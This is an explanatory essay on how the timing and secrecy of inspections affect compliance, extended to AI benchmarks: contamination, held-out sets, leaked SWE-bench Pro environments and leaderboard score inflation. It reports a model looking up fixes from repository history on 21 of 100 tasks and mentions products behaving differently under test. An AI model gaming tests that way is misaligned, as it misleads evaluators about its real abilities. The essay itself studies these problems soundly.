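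Lazear concludes that teachers should announce a test's content to students who find learning hard and keep it vague for those who find it easy. He also analyzes a case in which some topics take more effort to learn than others. There are 100 topics and 10 questions, each wrong answer carries a penalty of 0.5, and the effort of learning a topic ranges from 0 to 1 on the same scale. If most topics are near the top of that range, his assumptions imply that students learn an average of 2.5 topics when they know the questions and 0.25 when they don't. If most are near the bottom, they learn 7.5 topics when they know the questions and 9.75 when they don't.

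Teachers already vary how much they reveal about a test. Young children usually know which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of an exam. Lazear also expects vagueness to work better on people who would do much of the work anyway, such as teachers who care about their pupils' progress, because a small expected penalty is enough to get them to do the rest.

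Bevan and Hood worried that hospital managers who could predict nothing would become fatalistic. The slow learner gives up because he has correctly judged that the effort isn't worthwhile. A shorter list of material to study or a bigger reward will change that judgment, but more encouragement to study the whole syllabus won't.

Raising the stakes lets examiners reveal less about the test, but it also gives students and teachers a stronger reason to find out what usually comes up. Lazear cites an example from Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard, of a test that always asked about regular polygons and never about irregular ones. A teacher who noticed could skip irregular polygons without seeing any questions in advance.

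### Surprise visits to hospitals

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, tested surprise inspections in a randomized trial at 23 Danish public hospitals. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the inspectors and let it assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

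Teams of one doctor and one nurse made 16,202 usable ratings of the hospitals on 113 indicators, such as whether staff identified patients correctly and prescribed medicines safely. The inspectors found problems in 4.0% of ratings at the hospitals they surprised and 3.5% at the others. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points more problems at the surprised hospitals, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer to 2.5 points more. Ehlers and colleagues had planned for a difference between 10% and 5%.

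The trial rules out an effect that large, but not a smaller one that would still matter. An extra 2.5 percentage points on top of 3.5% would mean that announced visits missed about 40% of the problems. Ratings from the same hospital were also much more alike than expected, which made the estimate less precise.

A bigger difficulty is that the results had no consequences, because the organizers had agreed not to publish them or let them affect a hospital's accreditation. In the deterrence condition, *K* was therefore close to zero. Managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare, and Danish doctors were already complaining that accreditation took time away from patients. The trial is good evidence that surprise reveals little extra when the results have no consequences and most hospitals already meet the standards, but it is much weaker evidence about inspections that can close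 a hospital.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months and can withdraw accreditation. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller describes a study of these inspections led by Michael Barnett, a physician and health policy researcher at Harvard. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and compared patients who arrived during an inspection week with those who arrived in the three weeks before or after.

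The patients were on Medicare, the federal health insurance program that mainly covers older people. Of those who arrived during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very small. At major teaching hospitals the rate fell further, from 6.41% to 5.93%.

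The researchers suggest that staff concentrate harder when someone is watching. They found no change in most of what inspectors look for, such as infections and pressure sores, so preparation for the checklist doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The effect also disappeared soon after the inspectors left.

The study had no announced visits for comparison, so it is better evidence about the effect of observation than about the effect of surprise. If anything, it shows a limit of surprise. Hospitals due for a visit knew an inspector could come any week, yet mortality still fell when one arrived, so the threat alone doesn't seem to have kept staff at their most careful.

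### More visits or better-chosen ones

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits that were announced in advance. The experiment covered more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the government normally audited 4% of projects. Officials in a randomly selected group of villages were told that their project was certain to be audited. Engineers independently estimated the price and quantity of everything that went into each road, and Olken compared their figures with the villages' official accounts. The certain audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Getting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average.

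When auditors check 4% of projects, the penalty has to be more than 25 times the gain from stealing to deter a thief. When they check every project, it only has to exceed the gain. Olken found that the audits prevented more than enough theft to justify their cost, so an evaluator that can afford to check everyone may not need to keep secret whom it will check.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment covering 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's environmental regulator doubled its rate of inspection for a randomly selected group of these plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Inspectors became more than twice as likely to visit the plants in this group and to cite them for violations, but compliance rose only slightly.

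When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model this behavior. In their simulations, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

The likely reason is that the regulator imposed serious costs mainly on extreme polluters, and a random visit seldom finds one. In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection. So for most plants *K* was small, and doubling *p* made little difference. Letting the regulator choose plants still worked much better than selecting them at random, even though any favoritism in its choices would have worsened its results in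 this comparison.

The regulator still had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A few random visits could improve monitoring, since inspectors who visit only the plants they already suspect learn nothing about the others.

The Gujarat experiment compares ways of choosing which plants to inspect but doesn't address when to inspect them. A regulator can decide from experience that a dirty plant needs ten visits a year and still pick the ten dates at random.

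### Visits that everyone can see coming

Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, used unplanned variation in Los Angeles County's inspection scheduling to find out how much difference a little warning makes. Hotels, food courts and grocery stores there often contain several food businesses, which the county inspects separately and always without notice. An inspector sometimes visits only one of them in a day and sometimes several, in which case staff at the later ones may well have heard that an inspector is in the building.

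Makofske compared inspections of the same business on different days, using 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when a business was the only one at its location inspected that day than when others there were inspected too. The true effect of a warning could be larger, because the first business inspected on a multiple-visit day gets no warning either, and the records don't show the order. It could also be smaller if inspectors are less thorough when they have several kitchens to visit.

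Unannounced inspections can also become predictable over longer periods. American nursing homes have to pass an inspection roughly once a year to receive public money. The visits are unannounced, but federal rules require at least one every 15 months, so managers can estimate when to expect the next. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74% of inspections came 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. For about the first 35 weeks after an inspection, the chance of another was close to zero.

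Researchers combined daily payroll records with data on patients' care to measure how much effort each nursing home was making. Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected its violations. It then fell and stayed low until the next inspection approached. Patients' chances of surviving the following four weeks rose and fell in the same way, although their health on admission didn't change. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles increased their effort sooner, which suggests that they were responding to the schedule.

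Nursing homes may also make the inspection itself easier. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender found that homes responded to inspections by admitting fewer patients and temporarily discharging more. Gandhi and colleagues found only small changes of this kind.

Predictable dates are sometimes the better choice, however. It depends on what the work is for. Consider first a guard at a nuclear plant, who loses his job if his slacking causes an accident or if an inspector finds out about it. Suppose that the job is worth 1 to him if he works properly, and 2 if he slacks and nobody ever inspects. If he slacks until an inspection at time *T*, he loses everything he would have gained after it. He will work properly if

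2 × E[e^(−(*b* + *r*)*T*)] ≥ 2 − 1,

where *b* is the yearly rate at which slacking causes accidents, *r* is the rate at which he discounts the future, and E is the average over the possible inspection dates. This is the deterrence condition again, with delay weakening the penalty. If *b* + *r* is 1, inspections at fixed intervals have to come every 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. If an inspection is equally likely at every moment, one a year on average is enough.

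Random timing needs fewer visits here because a guard who slacks may lose his job over an accident before a distant inspection takes place. He therefore worries mainly about visits in the near future, and with random timing one could always come tomorrow.

The result reverses for an entrepreneur working toward a breakthrough. Slacking delays the breakthrough that would end the project, so an entrepreneur who slacks expects to still be there on inspection day, while one who works hard may have finished. A fixed date therefore deters slacking and often saves the investor an inspection. If inspections detect any past slacking, fixed intervals are cheapest when effort speeds up success more than it prevents disaster, and random timing is cheapest in the opposite case.

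When slacking leaves evidence only gradually, an inspection soon after the last one finds little new. The inspector should then wait a while after each visit before the period of random timing begins, and for some maintenance work should inspect at fixed intervals. But random timing is the better choice if a burst of work just before an inspection can hide earlier neglect, as when a student crams for an exam. Nursing homes seem to be in this position, because Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the effect of a week's effort on inspection results fades by about a quarter every week.

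*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four ways to time outside reviews of AI developers: when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an event that changes the risks, or through unannounced random spot checks. A predictable schedule gives the developer time to select documents and influence what its staff do. Reviews after an event depend on the developer reporting it, and the two sides may disagree about whether it calls for a review. A surprise visit gives the developer no notice to prepare staff or documents, and it doesn't depend on a reported event. It is less useful if the product itself behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software recognized an emissions test.

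### What surprise adds in nursing homes

Gandhi and colleagues used their estimates to simulate different inspection schedules. The schedules in the table all have the same penalties, choice of homes and number of inspections as now.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections |
| --- | --- |
| On a fixed date | 771 |
| As now, unannounced but roughly yearly | 886 |
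| Equally likely in every week | 978 |

Fully unpredictable timing saves 27% more lives than fully predictable timing with the same number of inspections, and the present system already achieves a little over half of that gain. Making the timing fully unpredictable would save another 92 lives a year, about as many as 10% more inspections would save. Increasing inspections by 25% would save another 226 lives a year with the present timing and about 247 with fully unpredictable timing, so each extra inspection is slightly more useful when the timing is unpredictable.

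Spreading the risk of inspection across weeks helps because homes respond strongly to a small risk and not much more to a large one. Suppose that a 2% risk of inspection in a given week leads to 10 units of extra effort that week, and an 8% risk leads to 16. Four weeks at 2% then produce an average of 10 units a week, compared with 4 for three weeks with no risk and one at 8%.

These are simulations from a model of the current system, and no state has tried the alternatives. They also count only the effort that homes make in anticipation of a visit. Inspectors also save lives by making homes correct the problems they find, and they would do much of that under any schedule, so surprise probably adds less than 27% to the total benefit of inspections. Most of the benefit comes from having inspections with consequences at all. The simulations still provide the best available estimate of the value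 of surprise, because they keep everything else the same.

Fully random timing would leave regulators slightly less well informed, because some homes would go a long time without a visit. On Gandhi and colleagues' scale, where 100% means knowing a home's current quality exactly, the average would fall from 56.3% to 54.8%. Random timing would also conflict with federal rules, which allow at most 15 months between visits. If every week carried the same chance of a visit and visits came every 53 weeks on average, about three gaps in ten would exceed that limit, and one in seven would exceed two years. A regulator could keep the 15-month limit and occasionally send inspectors back after a few weeks. Homes would still know when a visit was overdue, but after each visit they could no longer count on 35 weeks without another.

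## Held-out test questions

Inspectors mostly hide when they will come and whom they will check, while people who test AI models mostly hide the questions. As with an unseen exam, these testers publish which skill they are testing and how they score it, but they hide a *held-out set* of questions from the model's developers and keep it out of the training data.

A benchmark usually has to last longer than a school's exam paper, because people want to compare this year's model with last year's on the same questions. Language models also learn from a large share of the text on the internet, so a published question can end up in a model's training data by accident. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers to questions it couldn't otherwise solve.

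### How a public question reaches a model

Suppose researchers publish 500 questions with their answers so others can check the work. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people soon copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and larger datasets. An AI company's software then gathers these pages along with the rest of the web.

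Before training a model, a company may search its data for the benchmark's text and delete what it finds, but a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Some benchmark makers add a "canary string", a unique run of characters that companies can search for. This works only if copies of the benchmark keep the string and the company looks for it. Even a company that filters its data perfectly may train its model on text written by another model that was trained on the questions.

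Keeping the questions private blocks some of these routes and leaves others open.

| How a model could get an unfair advantage | Does a private set prevent it? |
| --- | --- |
| Training on the benchmark or a copy of it | Yes, unless the set leaks |
| Looking up the published answers during the test | Yes, unless the set leaks |
| Training on the material the questions came from | Only if that material is private too |
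| Training on questions kept from earlier test runs | Only if the developer keeps no records, or never receives the questions |
| Training on large numbers of similar questions | No |

### What three models remembered

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug or missing feature and the project's code from before programmers addressed it. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. The tests are hidden only during the run, and both they and the original fixes have been public for years as part of the projects.

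OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

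OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it knew, and could change its approach after each reply. Another model judged how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. In the cases that looked worst, a further check made sure that GPT-5's questions had not given away the answer. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published.

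All three models could reproduce some of the material. Given an identifier and part of a task's description, GPT-5.2 wrote the original fix, including the exact new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from that code word for word. Given only an identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task description and the fix, including the line numbers.

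These examples are convincing because nobody guesses a comment word for word. But they don't show that the models had seen the benchmark itself. The identifiers contain the project's name and the number of the original code change, so a model could have learned all this from the projects' public pages. The source makes no difference to the score, since the model knows the answer either way. OpenAI didn't give a count of how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so we can't tell from the analysis how many points memory added. OpenAI did report that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, because they knew details that the tests required and the descriptions left out.

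### When a gap between two scores means contamination

A private set allows a simpler check. Suppose that a model answers 78% of 500 public questions correctly and 70% of 500 private ones. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 2.6 to 13.4 points. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, luck would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, only about four times in a thousand.

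The model almost certainly does better on the public questions, but this proves contamination only if the public and private sets are equally hard. If a model that had seen neither set would also score 8 points lower on the private one, the gap is not evidence that this model memorized the public questions.

The safest way to make the sets equally hard is to write all 1,000 questions first and then publish a random 500. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the standard error already covers. If the evaluator didn't split the questions this way, it can test an older model that was trained before the public set came out. Suppose the older model scores 50% on the public questions and 46% on the private ones. Contamination can't explain that 4-point gap. Subtracting it from the newer model's gap leaves only 4 points, with a standard error of about 4, so chance could easily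 account for the rest.

GSM1k, from 2024, was an early attempt to match the difficulty of a public test, GSM8K. Its makers wrote more than a thousand grade-school math problems to resemble those in GSM8K, and compared how often people solved the problems in each set and how many steps the solutions took. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite accuracy drops of up to 13% on the new problems in model families such as Mistral. The leading models of the time lost little. Both sets are now too easy to separate the best models.

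The gap between public and private scores can be small even when a model has memorized many public answers. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the questions unaided and also remembers the answers to a fraction *m* of the public ones, easy and hard alike. Its public score is 70 + 30*m*, so a gap of 8 points means it remembers about 27% of them. A stronger model that can solve 95% unaided and remembers the same 27% gains only 1.3 points. The gap therefore tends to shrink as models improve, even if contamination stays the same. It also disappears if the private set has leaked as much as the public one.

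### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects with "copyleft" licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble. It held back another 858 tasks, from other copyleft projects, for later checks. The last 276 come from the private code of 18 startups.

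The licenses did not keep all of SWE-bench Pro out of training data. OpenAI also questioned models about this benchmark and found some contamination, but it was much rarer, and no model could recite a complete fix.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also withdraws the recommendation, because about 30% of the tasks turned out to be faulty. Models became much better at programming in those months, but different test conditions may also explain part of the rise. GPT-5 scored about 23% when the benchmark launched, and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page now lists it at 41.8%. That difference, presumably due to more generous settings, is a third as large as the eight-month rise.

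At the launch, GPT-5 scored about 23% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the startups' code, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, copied newer scores from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026. Scale tested four of the models on both sets with the same *harness*, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The margins in the last column are calculated from Scale's confidence intervals.

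| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap in points (95% margin) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 (± 6.3) |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 (± 7.0) |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 (± 7.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 (± 7.1) |

Three of the four gaps are too large to be explained by luck alone. But the public and private tasks weren't split at random from one pool. Code from a startup may be messier or less well documented than code from a popular open-source project, and that alone could explain a gap of about 10 points.

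If difficulty alone explained the losses, models with similar public scores should lose similar amounts. GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which may reflect something particular to the model, such as memory of the public projects. This evidence is weak because the margin of error on that difference is up to 10 points, and picking the two most different models out of four produces a large difference more often than the margin suggests.

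Comparing scores obtained under different conditions can easily make the gap look much larger. Morph's table lists GPT-5's private score of 14.9% next to its newer public score of 41.8%, a drop of 27 points, but the drop was about 8 points under comparable conditions at launch.

AI companies also run the public tasks themselves, with their own harnesses. Morph lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, taken from a collection of these results. Its highest listed score on the private tasks is 51.5%, but that is for a different model in a different harness. Claude Opus 5.5 had no entry on the private leaderboard, so the gap between its public and private scores can't be calculated.

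Answers can also leak through the test itself. In March 2026, a user of one harness reported that the SWE-bench Pro test environments contained each project's full history, including the later fix. Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the answer there in 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's developers closed the report within a week, but according to Morph, Scale has not said whether the scores in the table came from the corrected version.

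In another case, someone who had submitted a score of 570 out of 731 public tasks (78%) asked Scale not to publish it. They said they had written seven of the fixes after seeing earlier attempts fail, and that 371 of the results showed traces of later public code or public tests. Without this disclosure, the result would have looked like an ordinary good score.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen

The ARC-AGI tests, from a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, are meant to measure how well a system handles new problems. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions. Memorized answers would defeat the tests' purpose, so the designers guard the questions closely.

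The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides its games into 25 public, 55 "semi-private" and 55 fully private. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private games, which means sending the games to the companies' computers. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data but accepts that some may leak over time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also warns of some risk of leakage for the 120 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2.

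The fully private questions are for a yearly competition, where entrants submit a program that runs without internet access. The questions can therefore stay under the organizers' control, but the program has to fit on the hardware they provide. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes compressing an open model with 176 billion parameters to run on four modest graphics processors. Companies that won't hand over a model can't enter it.

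Scores on the hidden questions have risen fast anyway. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a basic harness and 99.9% with one that let it use OpenAI's own system for keeping track of earlier work. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

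Unless the private tasks leaked, contestants can't have memorized them, but they can practice on similar ones. The foundation describes developers asking a model to invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles cover so many of the possibilities that a hidden puzzle is usually similar to one the model has practiced.

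The foundation thinks this has happened to its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzle as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colors, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC-AGI's color code. This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material, though it could have learned the colors from the public puzzles alone.

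Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the test is meant to measure. A student who has practiced every kind of problem on the syllabus has done what an unseen exam is meant to encourage. If the test is meant to measure skill at this kind of puzzle, the model has done the same. But ARC-AGI is meant to measure the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and the practice raises the score more than it raises that ability. In response, the foundation tried to give the private ARC-AGI-3 games different mechanics from the public ones, so that practicing on the public games would help less.

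Hiding the mechanics makes the two sets harder to compare. The foundation's April 2026 report calls the public games "materially easier" than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so semi-private scores should be higher. The two documents conflict on which set is easier even though the foundation had tested every game on ten people. When deciding whether to verify an outside entry, the foundation now allows scores on the two sets to differ by up to 15 points for ARC-AGI-3, 10 for ARC-AGI-1 and 3 for ARC-AGI-2, whose sets it considers closely matched.

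It also tracks the gap over time, because if public and semi-private scores move closer together, the semi-private set may be leaking. This is a sensible warning sign, but the gap will also close as models approach 100% on both sets, even if nothing has leaked.

### Who can see the private questions

FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it has contained 338 problems since June 2026, of which only 12 are public. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and withholding problems from the public does not ensure that they are withheld from the company whose models are being tested.

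Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described its arrangement with OpenAI after contributors and researchers raised concerns. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about any of this. Epoch said in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that a verbal agreement ruled out training on the material.

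Such an agreement deals with contamination in the strict sense, but it doesn't stop a company from reading the problems to decide which skills to work on, or from testing several versions of a model on them and releasing the best. Companies without access can do neither, so even a small benefit would distort comparisons between companies' models.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* provides a useful check on whether access to test problems gave OpenAI an unfair advantage. It reports results on the 48 hardest problems. At the time, OpenAI had 28 of them with solutions, and Epoch had held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, including five of the 20 OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 it had (11%). An unfair advantage would normally produce a higher score on the problems OpenAI had. With so few problems, though, the result can't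 rule out a modest advantage, and it doesn't cover later models.

Comparing OpenAI's published scores with Epoch's is less informative. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that the two organizations may have used different harnesses, amounts of computing power and problems. OpenAI's early results covered 180 problems, while Epoch's covered 290.

Outsiders can't check the private problems for mistakes, just as they couldn't check the Federal Reserve's secret models. The June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems, although public tests such as SWE-bench Pro also contain many errors.

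Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is mostly public. Its makers published 2,500 questions and kept a smaller set private to check for overfitting. Most quoted scores are for the public questions, so they carry the usual risk of contamination. The private set helps readers judge those scores only if someone runs the same model on both sets and publishes the comparison.

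### Fresh and generated questions

An evaluator can publish everything and still test a model on questions it can't have seen, if the questions are newer than its training data. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from 2024, does this by recording the date each of its problems first appeared in a coding contest. A sudden drop in a model's score on problems published after its training data ends suggests that it memorized some of the older ones.

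Models may also score lower on newer problems because those problems are harder. Comparing several models can help rule this out. Suppose one model's score drops on problems from after March and another's drops on problems from after September. If each date matches the end of that model's training data, a change in difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

The drawback is that questions don't stay fresh, so the evaluator has to keep writing or collecting new ones. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that changing the test makes it hard to compare results over the years.

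Generating questions from a template takes less work than writing each one. A math problem template with two numbers that can each take 100 values yields 10,000 versions, and the evaluator can publish the template and keep secret only which versions are on the test. Memorizing answers is then useless, but a developer can generate practice questions from the same template. A high score shows that the model has mastered the template, which is enough if the template covers the whole skill being tested.

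Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing a benchmark in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and it needs only some of these to write an answer. Training requires the text itself. The benchmark's makers could therefore publish those numbers and keep the text secret. They would have to translate the numbers for each new model, and turning the numbers back into text must be impractical. The second requirement looks difficult to meet, because a model that can answer a question from the numbers can probably also repeat the question.

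### Rationing questions in computerized exams

Testing organizations faced a version of this problem when they moved exams onto computers. People could then take a test on many different days, with questions drawn from a shared pool, instead of all sitting one paper on the same day. In 1994 the coaching company Kaplan sent employees to take the computerized GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and memorize questions to show how easy this was.

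Many of these tests are adaptive, meaning the computer chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. Without limits, it keeps choosing the few questions that measure ability best, and these soon become widely known. Suppose a pool has 600 questions and each person answers 30. If the computer uses the whole pool evenly, two people share 1.5 questions on average. If it uses only 100 of the questions, they share nine.

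The difference grows when people share what they remember. If ten people write down every question they saw, their list will cover about 40% of an evenly used pool, and the next person can expect to recognize 12 of their 30 questions. If the questions all come from 100 favorites, the list will cover 97% of those, and the next person can expect to recognize about 29.

Test designers therefore limit how often each question appears. In the Sympson-Hetter method (1985), they first simulate the test to estimate how often the computer would choose each question. If it would choose a question for half of test-takers but the limit is one in five, it asks that question only 40% of the times it chooses it, and otherwise picks another. The replacement is usually a little less informative, so the test must be longer or its scores will be less precise.

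AI evaluators could ration their questions in the same way. They usually give a model every question in the set, so a company that secretly kept the questions would have the whole test after one run. If the evaluator sent each company a random 100 out of 500 private questions, one run would expose only a fifth of the test. However, the standard error of a score of 70% would rise from about 2.0 points to 4.6, which is too imprecise to separate models with similar scores. After five runs, each with a new random draw, the company would also have seen about two-thirds of the questions.

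## How repeated scores give a secret test away

Even if an evaluator keeps every question secret and sends a company only the final score, that score reveals some information about the questions because it depends on them. This information is a *score leak*. One score reveals very little, but selectors and training processes collect many scores.

### The luckiest of 27 versions

Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, and each would get 70% of all possible questions right. The company runs them on a secret test of 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points, so by luck some versions score 68% and others 72%. The best of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean, so the company can expect a top score of about 73%. On a fresh test, the winning version's expected score is still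 70%.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess in the top score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| 27 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points |

The best version's score is too high by an amount that grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with the size of the test. With 10,000 questions, the best of 27 versions would score only 0.9 points too high.

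Versions of the same model also tend to miss the same questions, so they share much of their luck. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves. If some versions really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real and the company has found a better model, but the score it publishes is still too high.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard with no fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Nobody can leak the questions in advance, because visitors make them up on the spot. The site converts the votes into scores, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

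Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could still look at all their private scores and publish only the best. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. Google tested 10, and the academic labs tested none.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much testing many variants raises the top score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised it by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena replied that these figures came from an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks toward zero as new visitors vote.

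Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 21 points, two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average, so chance easily explains a gap of 17. But a developer who can withdraw the lower score keeps only the luckier result. With the same margins, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high, which is between the two sides' estimates.

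In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a developer can test, for example to three at once. Arena's updated rules of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require neither. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. But if a developer tested a model before release, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It also removes a model that turns out to differ from the one tested.

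Fresh votes correct well for luck. If three-quarters of a model's votes come after its release, the excess due to luck falls to a quarter of its original size. They don't correct for anything that voters consistently overrate, such as a particular style, because the new voters overrate it too.

Private testing also helps developers because Arena gives them conversations from the tests for improving their models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be different.

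### Reconstructing answers from scores

Someone who combines the scores from many submissions can get much further than someone who just keeps the submission with the best score. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe how to do this in a contest where every hidden answer is yes or no. The contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps every set that scores above 50%, and then answers each question with the majority answer among the kept sets. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

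The table gives approximate expected scores for a test with 4,000 hidden answers.

| Sets of random guesses | Best single set | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

The contestant knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt ran this attack on a copy of the scoring system at Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. The leaderboard score became increasingly inflated, while the same submission stayed at chance on 8,000 answers not used in the scoring.

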